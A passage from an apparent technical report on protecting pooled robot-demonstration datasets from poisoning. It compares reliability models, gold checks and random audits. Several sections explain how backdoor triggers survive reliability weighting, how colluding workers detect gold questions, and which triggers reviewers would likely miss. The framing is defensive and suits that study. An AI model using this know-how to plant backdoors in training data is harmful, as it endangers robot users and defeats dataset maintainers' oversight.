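It also requires the reviewers' errors to be independent. Suppose one person runs both of the weaker accounts in the example and submits identical answers from each. The two accounts agree with each other on 100% of episodes, and each still agrees with the honest expert on 58%. The same formula gives an accuracy of 100% for the two accounts and 58% for the expert. Honest reviewers can cause a milder version of this problem if they all watch from a camera angle that hides the edge of the square, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

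A reviewer's accuracy must also be stable across tasks and over time. A single error table can't describe a reviewer who judges Lego bricks well but surgical suturing badly, or one who stops paying attention after an hour.

Finally, most of the weight has to lie with people who are better than guessing. Edges of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 would produce the same agreement percentages as 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the data cannot distinguish three reviewers who are better than guessing from three who are worse. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) simulated a case that breaks this condition, in which three annotators labeled the same questions, one of them right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. On a dataset of four-option science questions, a language model trained on the labels inferred by Dawid and Skene's method answered 19.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 44.9%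 for a model trained on all the raw labels. The paper describes the two bad annotators as near-random, but random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so they were closer to a majority of saboteurs.

Dawid and Skene's model did much better with real workers. In one test, Ghiasvand and colleagues used the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate of about 4,000 workers who had labeled whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. A language model trained on Dawid and Skene's inferred labels reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for majority voting and 96.3% for training on the true labels.

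Reviews of this kind would catch a fair amount of poison because many attackers plant a visible failure. An attentive reviewer would mark both the frozen arm in the Lego study and the dropped load in Zhang and colleagues' workshop experiment as "failed". If reviewers also say whether the instruction fits the episode, they should notice when the robot performs a different task. They would not catch the red square that Kalra and colleagues added to correct driving, because those episodes did go well. Combining the reviewers' answers, however carefully, cannot reveal a problem that none of them was asked about.

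Three reviews per episode is a lot to ask of volunteers, and REALM offers a way to manage with one. It trains a prediction model and the annotators' expertise together, assuming that annotator $i$ gives an item the label $y$ with probability

$$e_i\,\hat P(y)+(1-e_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $e_i$ is the annotator's expertise, $\hat P(y)$ is the probability that the prediction model gives to that label, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. The formula assumes that an annotator either gives the label the model would predict or picks one at random. Because the prediction model treats similar items similarly, it can make up for the lack of repeated labels. An annotator who keeps contradicting others' labels on similar comments gets a low expertise estimate. With one label per Wikipedia comment, REALM reached 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. On a dataset labeled by trained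 raters of similar quality, it made practically no difference.

This version works less well when there are only two possible labels, because random picks are then right half the time and look a lot like real answers. On one two-option dataset, REALM estimated the expertise of an annotator who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28, although it still ranked that annotator first. A pool that can get only one review per episode should probably offer more choices than "failed" and "succeeded", such as "never gripped the brick", "dropped it early" and "did a different task".

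### From labels to actions

Ghiasvand and colleagues took their mixture from imitation learning, which trains policies on demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) had used it to judge the demonstrators, without reviewers. Its method, ILEED, needs only a record of who made each demonstration.

ILEED allows a person to be good at some things and bad at others. Each demonstrator $i$ gets a vector of skills $u_i$, and a network turns each state $s$, meaning what the robot observes at that moment, into a vector $f(s)$ of how much each skill matters there. The demonstrator's expertise in that state is the inner product of the two, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

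$$\rho_i(s)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\langle f(s),u_i\rangle\big)$$

If the robot chooses from a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

$$\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the estimate of the best policy. Training adjusts the policy, the skill vectors and the state network together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise value is 1, the method reduces to ordinary behavior cloning.

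In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, the best policy in one state picks the first of three actions 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One demonstrator follows this policy exactly, while the other picks the first action only 40% of the time. Behavior cloning averages the two and picks it 60% of the time. ILEED models the second demonstrator as following the best policy about one time in seven and otherwise choosing at random, and it recovers the 80%. Data from one state would not be enough, because a more decisive policy combined with two less expert demonstrators would fit equally well. The method has to link states that require the same skills, and Beliaev and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these links determine the right policy.

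Differentiating the log of the mixture shows how expertise affects what the policy learns. Each recorded action has the same influence as in behavior cloning, multiplied by a weight:

$$w=\frac{\rho\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\rho\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+(1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

This is the probability, according to the current model, that the demonstrator was following the best policy rather than guessing. For continuous actions such as joint positions, ILEED instead assumes that the actions of less expert demonstrators vary more around the best action, and divides the variance by $\rho$. With a single bell curve, the actions of a demonstrator with expertise 0.5 get half as much weight in training the policy as those of a demonstrator with expertise 1.

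ILEED needs little information, but pools would have trouble supplying it because they seldom record who operated the robot. The "demonstrator" would have to be a laboratory or an account, so a careful operator would share an expertise value with a careless one. ILEED would also need to be adapted for policies trained by flow matching, such as smolVLA, because their loss is not a log-likelihood.

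### How much it helps with honest operators

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on robomimic, a benchmark of human demonstrations, using a task in which a simulated arm has to pick up a square nut and put it on a rod. Six people recorded 50 demonstrations each, and the benchmark's creators had rated two of them as better, two as okay and two as worse. The comparison method, BC-RNN, is behavior cloning with a network that remembers earlier steps. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

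| Operators | Demonstrations | BC-RNN | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 100 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 300 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | | 61.6 | 66.4 |

ILEED's average gain of 4.8 points is respectable, but a method that tells good operators from bad ones should help most when the group contains both, and ILEED helped less in mixed groups. The gain was about 7 points for pairs of operators from the same class, about 4 points when two classes were combined, and zero for all six operators together. The two people in each class may differ greatly, or ILEED may help with small datasets for some reason unrelated to expertise, since the larger groups also had more data. Small differences in setup could matter too,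 because Beliaev and colleagues copied the BC-RNN figures from the original robomimic study.

The BC-RNN column gives a reason for caution about using reliability estimates to exclude people. Adding the two worst operators' demonstrations to those of the two best raised the success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%, without any weighting. A hundred demonstrations from the worst operators were much less useful than a hundred from the best, but adding them still helped substantially.

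In these runs each operator had a single expertise value, because letting it vary by state had not improved the results. Varying it did help in a simulated sequence of three small grid-world tasks, where each of three demonstrators was skilled at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The policy averaged a reward of 0.70 with expertise that varied by state and 0.19 with a single value per demonstrator. The best demonstrator scored 0.44.

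ILEED also performed well when nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost at random. In a grid world with moving obstacles, its reward was 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavior cloning. But Beliaev and colleagues generated the bad actions with the same formula that ILEED assumes, and demonstrators who act at random don't consistently make the same mistake. If all nine did, the likelihood would favor treating that mistake as the best policy and the one competent demonstrator as the poor performer.

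ILEED estimated the reliability of human chess players, divided into five groups by rating, using endgames from about 10 million online games. It ranked all five groups correctly without seeing the ratings, but its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933, and the top two groups differed by 0.0001. A maintainer could use such estimates to rank groups, but would struggle to choose a cutoff.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) presented a successor, LEOS-IL, in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They object that ILEED treats bad actions as random and assumes that everyone's demonstrations cover the same states. LEOS-IL instead assumes that every recorded step comes from either a good policy or a bad one, and that demonstrators differ only in how often they use the good one. It trains a network to predict who recorded each step, and gives a high score to steps that look typical of the more expert demonstrators.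 Each demonstrator's share of high-scoring steps becomes their new expertise estimate, and the method alternates between scoring steps and estimating expertise, much as in EM. Because the method can swap the "good" and "bad" labels, an expert has to check between one and five steps. The robot then practices, with the score as its reward.

Pan and colleagues built six artificial demonstrators for simulated walking and swimming robots by mixing steps from a well-trained policy and a poorly trained one. When the share of good steps ranged from 10% to 90%, LEOS-IL estimated the shares almost exactly. On the four-legged ant robot, it reached a reward of about 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for behavior cloning. When the true shares were only 5% to 15%, LEOS-IL still ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated the shares for the ant, at 15% to 25%.

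Most of that gap in reward may come from practice, which ILEED doesn't use. Practice is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a pool's maintainers could hardly arrange it for every arm, kitchen and operating room in the data. The estimates of expertise are more useful for a pool, although two clearly different policies mixed in fixed proportions are a much easier case than six people with different habits.

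### Why a trigger survives

These methods detect contributors who are often wrong, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without being wrong often. Suppose an attacker submits 100 good episodes and three poisoned ones. About 3% of the attacker's episodes are bad, compared with 20% for an honest novice who drops the brick one time in five. Any model that gives each person one number will rate the attacker as more reliable than the novice, so a maintainer who excludes the lowest-rated contributors will exclude the novice first. The attacker needs only 25 minutes of recording for the 100 good episodes, at 15 seconds each.

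Expertise that varies by state sounds like the solution, because the attacker could be reliable in ordinary states and unreliable in triggered ones. The formulas suggest that it would not work. This is an argument and not an experimental result. Write $\tau(x)$ for a triggered observation and $a^\dagger$ for the planted action, as before. If only the attacker's episodes contain the trigger, the triggered steps contribute terms of just one kind to the log-likelihood:

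$$\log\left[\rho\,\pi_\theta(a^\dagger\mid\tau(x))+\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right]$$

For any expertise above zero, this likelihood grows as the policy gives more probability to the planted action. Once that probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, the likelihood also grows with the expertise $\rho$. It is therefore highest when the policy copies the attacker and the model treats the attacker as an expert on triggered states. No honest demonstrator has visited those states, so no honest data contradict this. Beliaev and colleagues' proofs assume that every demonstrator visits every state with nonzero probability, and a trigger is designed to violate that assumption.

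Low expertise would not protect the policy for long either. Suppose an action has 256 possible values, as in the models that O'Neill and colleagues trained, and the attacker's expertise is 0.1. At first the policy gives the planted action a probability of about 1/256, and the weight $w$ is 0.1. By the time that probability reaches 0.9, the weight is 0.96, so the policy would learn the planted action slowly at first and then faster.

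This argument is incomplete because a neural network does not treat a triggered scene as a new state from the start. Early in training, it processes a table with an odd object on it much like any other table, so honest demonstrations do contradict the planted action for a while. Ghiasvand and colleagues report that REALM reduces the weight of unreliable annotators early on, before the model has memorized their labels. An account that submitted only poisoned episodes might lose its influence in the same way before the policy learned the trigger. This would help by forcing attackers to contribute good data as well. However, if an attacker submitted 100 good episodes for every three bad ones, their overall estimated expertise would hardly drop.

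LEOS-IL has a similar weakness because of how it converts guesses about who recorded a step into scores. When only one person has recorded a step, the loss is lowest if the step scores 1 for a person whose expertise is above the pool's average and 0 for a person below it. LEOS-IL would therefore mark planted steps as optimal if the attacker is mostly a good demonstrator. It would mark them as worthless if the attacker is mostly a bad one, but it would also mark an honest novice's steps as worthless in a kitchen that nobody else has recorded.

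Structural errors fall in between. If one operator in ten releases the brick too early, the other nine have acted differently in nearly the same state, which is evidence against that operator. A single expertise value will still barely reflect the mistake, because it takes up perhaps 20 of the 450 steps in an episode. An expertise value that varies by state could reflect it in principle, but a policy that can represent several clusters of actions may keep the early release as one of them.

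### Attacks on reliability models

For labeling tasks, Miao and colleagues designed malicious workers who behave well most of the time in order to defeat Dawid and Skene's model. The model soon assigns a low accuracy to workers who always contradict the others, which removes their influence. The malicious workers instead agree with the honest ones on items where the outcome is already settled, and give false answers where the vote is close. An optimization program chooses their answers to maximize the number of changed results plus a bonus for the malicious workers' estimated accuracy.

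One test used 2,134 photographs of smiling faces, which 64 workers had labeled as showing real enjoyment or not. Two malicious workers who labeled 250 photographs each changed the result for more than 10% of the photographs. When 27% of the workers were malicious, nearly half of the results changed. Workers who answered at random or always contradicted the consensus had very little effect. The model rated the malicious workers as highly accurate.

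These attackers knew all the honest workers' answers, which is a strong assumption, but the attack still worked to some extent when they could see only 30% of the items. The number of answers per item seems to matter more. The photographs had about eight honest labels each, whereas in a set of tweets with 20 labels each, the attack never changed more than about 2% of the results. A robot dataset with three reviewers per episode would be much closer to the vulnerable photographs than to the tweets. Someone who submits poisoned episodes and uses a few other accounts to review episodes would also know exactly which reviews to falsify.

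*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that is closer to a backdoor attack. The malicious workers didn't know the other workers' answers. They answered truthfully except on a chosen set of tasks, which made up 20% of a dataset of product comparisons and 10% of a dataset of tweets. As the number of malicious workers increased, accuracy over all tasks rose, because most of their answers were true, while accuracy on the targeted tasks fell. A maintainer who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the attack, just as one who tests a policy only on clean tasks would miss a backdoor.

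Dawid and Skene's model was among the most robust methods when malicious workers always lied, but among the least robust when they lied only on targeted tasks, because it rated them as reliable based on their other answers. Two methods did better against the targeted attack. One was a neural network with no explicit rating for each worker, and the other was a form of majority voting that penalizes workers for answers few others gave. Both still depended on honest answers to the targeted tasks, and the attack was harder to resist in the dataset with three answers per task than in the one with 20. In a pool of robot demonstrations, a scene that contains a backdoor's trigger has no honest answers at all. The attackers also targeted a larger share of tasks than backdoors usually do. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that when attackers spread their lies over more tasks, Dawid and Skene's model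 eventually became better at detecting them, so a contributor who lies in 3% of episodes should be harder to find than one who lies in 20%.

Robot actions are mostly numbers and not categories, so attacks on numerical ratings are relevant too. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, who are not the team behind *MolmoAct2*, studied methods that combine ratings in a weighted average and give more weight to people whose ratings are usually close to it. If $D_u$ is the sum of the squared distances between worker $u$'s ratings and the current averages, one common method sets the weight to

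$$w_u=\log\frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_u}$$

The attackers stay within the range of the honest ratings and rate like everyone else on items they cannot shift much. This lowers $D_u$ and raises their weight on the items they can shift. They ended up with higher weights than the honest workers. In a dataset of texts rated for emotion from −100 to 100, making 10% of the workers malicious produced an average squared error of 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of a little under 10 points.

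Fang and colleagues propose two defenses. For each item, the first sorts workers by the rating they gave, divides them into four or five groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. It requires no knowledge of the attack. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most, but the organizer has to know that an attack is happening and how many attackers there are. Both defenses reduced the damage, but neither eliminated it. The second reduced it more, as expected given the extra information it uses. With 30% malicious workers, the first still left a squared error of 14.57 in a dataset of temperature forecasts, which corresponds to an error of nearly 4 degrees.

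Neither defense seems likely to work on demonstrations directly. The median needs several people's values for the same item, and only the attacker provides values for a triggered scene. Even in ordinary scenes, taking the median separately for each joint could produce a pose that no operator used. Voting among models trained on different contributors' data would avoid the need for shared items but would require training many models.

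A defense that removes the most influential contributors could do harm. A well-hidden trigger is designed to have almost no effect on what the policy does in ordinary scenes, so leaving out the attacker's data would change very little in any test without the trigger. Leaving out the only hospital that contributed recordings from a particular surgical robot would change the results a great deal, so the defense would remove that hospital's data.

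## Checking contributors against known answers and random audits

Attackers can fool a reliability model because it compares contributors only with each other. A pool's maintainers can avoid this with gold checks, which are tasks whose answers they already know. They can also audit the pool by inspecting a random sample of submissions.

### Gold questions in paid labeling

Organizers of paid labeling mix gold questions, whose answers they already know, in with ordinary ones and don't tell workers which are which. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Figure Eight, a commercial platform. A new worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions. After that, each page has nine ordinary questions and one gold question. To count as trusted, a worker must answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right.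 No worker sees the same gold question twice.

A good gold question has an undisputed answer, looks like the ordinary questions, and doesn't appear so often that people recognize it. Checco and colleagues point out that avoiding repeating questions too often requires a large set, but a large set is expensive because experts have to write the answers and the organizer pays workers for labels that add nothing to the dataset. In one of their examples, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job.

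It takes less work to write a few gold questions by hand and have a program generate more from them. For the Lego task, a program could take an episode in which the brick reaches the square and cut off the last five seconds, or attach the instruction for a different task. The right answer is then "failed" or "wrong instruction", and nobody has to watch the new version to label it.

The known answer to a gold question has to be right, because a wrong one penalizes the people who were paying attention. Models are not yet a dependable source of these answers. For *ProcVLM* (2026), people checked 92,465 robot recordings that software had divided into described subtasks. Only 49% passed, and only 33% of those from DROID, though the test was strict. One wrong description or a boundary more than a second off failed the whole recording.

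*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of checks should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 100 items would get ten checks. The rule comes from work on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price.

Ten checks give only a rough measure of a contributor's accuracy. A novice who makes a mistake 20% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all ten right ($0.8^{10}$). With a pass mark of 70%, the same novice passes 88% of the time, and someone who is right only half the time passes 17% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would turn away many people whose demonstrations are useful, as those from the worst operators were in the robomimic comparison.

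Workers can also learn from gold questions. Hettiachchi and colleagues had workers draw boxes around every face in a photograph and tried five common ways to improve the results, including bonuses and splitting up the task. Only "visible gold", in which workers see how they did on the gold questions as they work, improved them. The best version increased the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% compared with a version without it. But the feedback also reveals which questions were checks.

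Known answers are harder to find when reasonable people disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied preference data, for which people read two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Many pairs have no right answer, just as there is no single right way for a robot to approach a brick. To find the pairs that do, they use a reward model to predict the probability $\hat P$ that people prefer the first answer, and keep the pairs with the largest $|\hat P - 1/2|$. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human choice for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with predictions furthest from 1/2. They suggest that experts then review the selected pairs.

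They also ran an experiment with 90 paid annotators to compare these questions with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared the accuracy of ordinary work by annotators who got every check right with that of annotators who missed at least one. The gap was wider for the disguised questions; obvious checks mostly test whether an annotator is paying attention.

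Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. Their theory predicts that annotators who want a bonus will reduce their effort until they only just pass, so extra checks help less than they would if effort stayed fixed. With $n$ checks, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, whereas with fixed effort it would shrink exponentially. Going from 25 checks to 100 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

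### Simulated lenses in Space Warps

The citizen-science project Space Warps relies heavily on planted answers. Its volunteers look for strong gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend light from a galaxy behind them into arcs or multiple images. In *Space Warps*, Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) divided a sky survey into about 430,000 images for the first search and expected to find roughly 100 lenses. A volunteer who never reported a lens would have been right more than 99.9% of the time, so accuracy on the real images was almost useless as a measure of skill.

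The team therefore added simulated lenses to real survey images, 5,712 in all, and used 450 images that experts had found to contain no lenses. These test images made up two in five of the first images a volunteer saw, falling to one in ten after 60 images. Volunteers classified each one without knowing it was a check and got feedback immediately. About 37,000 people made 11 million classifications in eight months.

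Space Warps still works this way. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, describe a search of images from the Euclid space telescope in which volunteers made over 4.5 million classifications of 300,000 objects. Each volunteer has one skill value for recognizing lenses and another for recognizing non-lenses:

$$S=\frac{1+\text{number of checks of that kind answered correctly}}{2+\text{number of checks of that kind seen}}$$

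A new volunteer has a skill of 1/2 on both lenses and empty images, so their vote doesn't change the estimated probability that an image contains a lens. Someone who has correctly judged eight planted lenses and eight empty images has a skill of 0.9 on both. If that person reports a lens, the odds that the image contains one are multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Six such reports in a row raise the probability from the 1 in 5,000 that Marshall and colleagues assumed to above their 95% threshold.

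This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in Dawid and Skene's model, but the error rates come from the planted images. So several accounts run by one person can't raise their skill values by agreeing with each other. Always lying doesn't work either, because a volunteer who gets every check wrong has a skill near 0, and the formula reverses their votes.

In the first search, the weighted votes found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues weighted all votes equally, the share found stayed below 80%, and below 60% in a second round with harder images.

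*Space Warps II* (2015) reports that volunteers did less well on real lenses than on simulated ones, recovering about 65% of the lenses astronomers already knew in the same survey. The team had deliberately left out simulations that were hard to spot because volunteers were supposed to learn from the examples. Similarly, maintainers of a pooled robot dataset who planted only obvious failures would overestimate how well their reviewers detect bad demonstrations.

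Sometimes the experts' answer is uncertain. In *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 769 volunteers graded candidates on a four-step scale from definite lens to non-lens, and the team compared their grades with the consensus of about 50 researchers. The researchers often disagreed with each other, and one researcher's grade was worth only 1.9 volunteers' grades. Surgical demonstrations would probably have the same problem, so gold checks should use only clear cases, such as a dropped needle.

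### Counterparts for robot data

There are many good ways to move a brick, so a gold check for operators has to measure the outcome, not the motion. In a simple qualification task, the operator places the brick on the square twenty times before contributing, and the maintainers record how far from the center it lands and how long each attempt takes. Operators could also repeat a standard scene with the brick in a marked position, say once every fifty episodes. This would reveal fatigue or a bumped camera. Maintainers can test the people who review recordings by planting faulty episodes, such as one in which the gripper lets go too early.

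*RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to trying a qualification task with members of the public. The team put a two-armed robot near a university café, where 231 people recorded 817 episodes in two weeks, mostly of picking up candy. New users first did a tutorial of less than a minute, in which they touched the table with each gripper. The team later graded the tutorials and the tasks by hand. People who did the tutorial smoothly tended to record better demonstrations, but the correlation was loose, and the team suggests using tutorial performance only as a first filter.

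Users' self-ratings were less informative. Users who rated themselves low had lower quality scores, but the scores of those who rated themselves high ranged from poor to excellent. The café's leaderboard awarded points for episodes that users had marked as successful themselves, which is a good reason to check a few of them.

*IMBench* (2026) required far more preparation. Its operators recorded 50 to 60 training trajectories on each task before contributing, and repeated a calibration at the start of every session. A person then rated each episode from 1 to 5 and discarded anything below 4. But all ten operators were graduate students or research staff, and an open pool that required 50 practice runs per task would probably lose most of its volunteers.

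The validation rules of *PUPPET* (2026), a remote-operation platform, include consistency across repeated trials, which is partly similar to repeating a standard scene. The paper says that no established standard exists for validating such data. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), the operator gets written feedback right after each episode, which is close to visible gold. *RoboCade* (2025), which turns remote data collection into a game for the general public, leaves awarding points for quality to future work.

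Programs that already employ reviewers could easily add planted faulty episodes. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), quality-control staff watch the videos and judge them by twelve criteria. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 40,543 episodes performed by two-armed robots. One team operated the robots, a second wrote the descriptions, and a third audited a "statistically significant sample" of them. In either program, planting a few faults a week would show how many real ones the reviewers miss.

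### Passing the checks on purpose

A qualification task measures an operator's skill, so an attacker who is very good at placing bricks will pass every time and can then submit anything. Gold checks in labeling work because they are hidden, but a demonstrator will almost certainly notice a request to put the brick on a marked spot. Disguising the request wouldn't help much, because attackers choose which of their own episodes to poison and can leave the requested ones clean.

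Even well-hidden checks are weak against someone who rarely lies. Suppose a reviewer gives false answers on a random 3% of episodes and can't tell which ones are planted. The chance of answering all 20 planted episodes correctly is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, and a single false answer wouldn't bring anyone below a 70% pass mark. A reviewer who only wants to approve an accomplice's three poisoned episodes can judge everything else honestly and get a perfect score.

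A reviewer who wants to skip the work and still pass has to identify the gold questions, the ones with known answers. Checco and colleagues designed a system that would help a group of workers do this. A browser plug-in turns each question into a short fingerprint, which stays nearly the same if the wording changes slightly, and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often each question has come up. An organizer typically wants three answers to an ordinary question but shows the gold questions to everyone, so the gold questions soon have much higher counts.

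The example uses 2,000 ordinary questions, 100 gold ones and Figure Eight's default settings. A worker who does the quiz and one page sees 11 gold questions. After 100 workers have done this, each gold question has appeared about 11 times and each ordinary one at most three times. Without needing the answers, the server fits two bell curves to these counts and sends each worker the probability that a question is gold.

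Checco and colleagues tested this in simulations using logs from two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in, answered the flagged questions as they originally had, and guessed on any gold question it missed. In the first job, with 336 workers, average accuracy on the gold questions never fell below the 70% pass mark, even when an unusually high 12.4% of questions were gold. With fewer gold questions or fewer answers per ordinary question, workers could finish in about a fifth of the original time once the server had enough data. In the second job, with 230 workers and 4.3% gold questions, accuracy fell by 4% and workers saved about half their time.

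This result depends heavily on the assumption that every worker colludes. By the paper's estimate, colluding would save workers hardly any time if only 10% of them took part. Real people also behaved better than the simulated ones. In a separate experiment, 244 workers classified product reviews, some of them using a plug-in that marked the gold questions. When the marks were always right, workers spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, and average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. However, they knew that the plug-in came from the person who had set the task, so the experiment is not a strong test of whether people will cheat.

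Any gold set that many people share is vulnerable because its questions repeat, and the repeats can be counted. Showing the least-used gold questions first barely hindered the attack in the simulation. Checco and colleagues consider it ideal to generate a new and sufficiently different question each time. A robot pool is fairly well placed to do this because it has thousands of episodes to shorten or mislabel, and it could use each altered episode only once. The altered copy shouldn't appear in the same reviewer's queue as the original.

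### How many episodes to audit

An audit doesn't depend on how a contributor behaves when tested, because it looks at the data that will go into training. If a pool has $N$ episodes, $m$ of them poisoned, and reviewers open $n$ at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned episode is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

One poisoned episode is enough if the maintainers then look at everything else from the same contributor. But reviewers can open a poisoned episode without recognizing it, so the last column of the table assumes that they recognize half of the poisoned episodes they open, independently of each other.

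| Episodes in the pool | Poisoned | Reviewed | Sample includes one | Reviewers recognize one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | 3 | 30 | 25% | 13% |
| 323 | 3 | 204 | 95% | 68% |
| 323 | 3 | 323 | 100% | 88% |
| 22,900 | 229 | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 22,900 | 3 | 300 | 4% | 2% |
| 22,900 | 3 | 14,500 | 95% | 68% |

The first three rows use the numbers from the Lego study. Reviewing about a tenth of the data would probably miss the attack, and a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned episode requires 204 reviews. If reviewers recognize only half of the poisoned episodes they watch, reviewing all 323 episodes still leaves a one in eight chance of missing all three poisoned ones.

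The other rows use the size of the community data behind smolVLA. For a pool of that size, how well reviews work depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a share of the pool or only a fixed number of episodes. If the attacker needs 1% of the pool, 300 reviews are enough to draw a poisoned episode with 95% probability, and the same number would be enough for a pool ten times larger. Finding a share $q$ with 95% probability takes about $3/q$ reviews, or $3/(rq)$ if reviewers recognize a fraction $r$ of the poisoned episodes they open. If the attacker needs only three episodes whatever the size of the pool, 300 reviews are unlikely to find any of them.

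At 15 seconds per episode, as in the Lego task, reviewers can watch 300 episodes in 75 minutes and 14,500 in about 60 hours, which a few volunteers could finish in a month. Improving the recognition rate is harder than finding time to watch, and extra sampling doesn't help if reviewers never notice the trigger.

Maintainers could also review a few episodes from every account instead of sampling the pool as a whole. Three episodes from each of the 377 users in the *MolmoAct2* selection would make 1,131 reviews. If an account had uploaded only three episodes, all poisoned, every one would be reviewed. An attacker who hid three among 100 good ones would have about a 9% chance of having at least one reviewed, the same as if the 1,131 reviews were spread over the whole pool. Sampling by account therefore slows attackers by making them contribute good data first, but it doesn't stop them.

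Audits are much better at measuring ordinary noise. If 10% of a contributor's episodes are truncated, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them and will give a rough idea of how common the problem is. The third team at FineART was looking for inaccurate and incomplete descriptions, and a sample of a few hundred is adequate for errors that affect several percent of a dataset.

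### What a reviewer could notice

Whether reviewers would recognize a poisoned episode depends on the trigger, the planted behavior and what they were asked to look for. The estimates below are based on how the attacks work, not on measurements of real reviewers.

Reviewers usually look at the robot's motion. *RoboMIND* (2024), which preceded RoboMIND 2.0, lists eight criteria: unnecessary contact, jerky movement, repeated grasping, a shaking arm, collisions before grasping, distorted images, failed placement and a gripper out of view. Failed placement covers the frozen arm and the dropped load, but none of the eight concerns the wording of the instruction, extra objects on the table or the arm's starting pose. An episode in which the robot smoothly carries out a different task, as in BackdoorVLA's poisoned episodes, could therefore pass them all.

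Rejecting a bad episode doesn't necessarily expose the attack. If a reviewer attributes a dropped load to clumsiness and deletes only that episode, the attacker's other poisoned episodes stay in the pool. To find them, the maintainers would have to review more of a contributor's work after every serious failure, which honest novices might find discouraging.

A nonsense word such as "!Imperio" is the easiest trigger to spot if reviewers see the instruction next to the video and know that odd words matter. They could still mistake it for a typo. Choghari and colleagues had to correct typos before they could count the objects in FineART's descriptions, and community uploads include instructions like "task desc". A reviewer who has seen dozens of these may overlook another strange word.

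An ordinary trigger word is hard for a reviewer to spot. "Carefully place the blue Lego on the black square" isn't suspicious, and might even look like the work of a conscientious contributor. FineART contains 110,299 different subtask descriptions, so unusual phrasing isn't a useful warning sign. The reviewer would have to notice that the robot misbehaves in every episode from this contributor that contains "carefully" and in none of the contributor's other episodes. People who see episodes one at a time in random order won't notice that.

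A household object is somewhere in between. A coffee mug at the edge of the Lego study's bare workspace would stand out. It would not in FineART, because the descriptions name 657 classes of objects and operators got a new set of objects every five episodes. This variety is good for training but makes it easier for an attacker to hide an object in plain view. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the mug if they saw all of one contributor's failed episodes side by side, since it would be in each of them.

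A person watching the video would probably miss a slightly shifted starting pose, but a program can measure it from the recorded joint positions. This check works best when every recording should begin from the same position, as at the café, where the robot's arms rose to a home position before the user took over. In a pool that combines many arms and laboratories, normal starting poses vary much more, so an unusual one is weak evidence of a problem.

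Maintainers could measure how often reviewers recognize triggers by planting some themselves. They could add a mug, a strange word or a shifted pose to a few dozen episodes, mix these with ordinary episodes, and count how many of the planted ones the reviewers mark as suspicious. With 100 planted episodes of one kind, the standard error of the recognition rate is at most five percentage points. Maintainers could then replace the assumed value of one half for $r$ with a measured one, at least for the kinds of trigger they thought to plant. They would have to make sure to delete the planted episodes before anyone trained on the pool.

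## Filters, expert review and repetition in citizen science

Reviewers who audit episodes at random spend most of their time on good ones. eBird, which collects sightings from birdwatchers, instead uses a program to choose which records experts review. iNaturalist asks other volunteers to confirm each photograph of a plant or animal, and projects that run calculations on volunteers' computers repeat some of those calculations. Each approach has a counterpart for robot recordings, though the resources required differ greatly.

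### How eBird chooses records for experts

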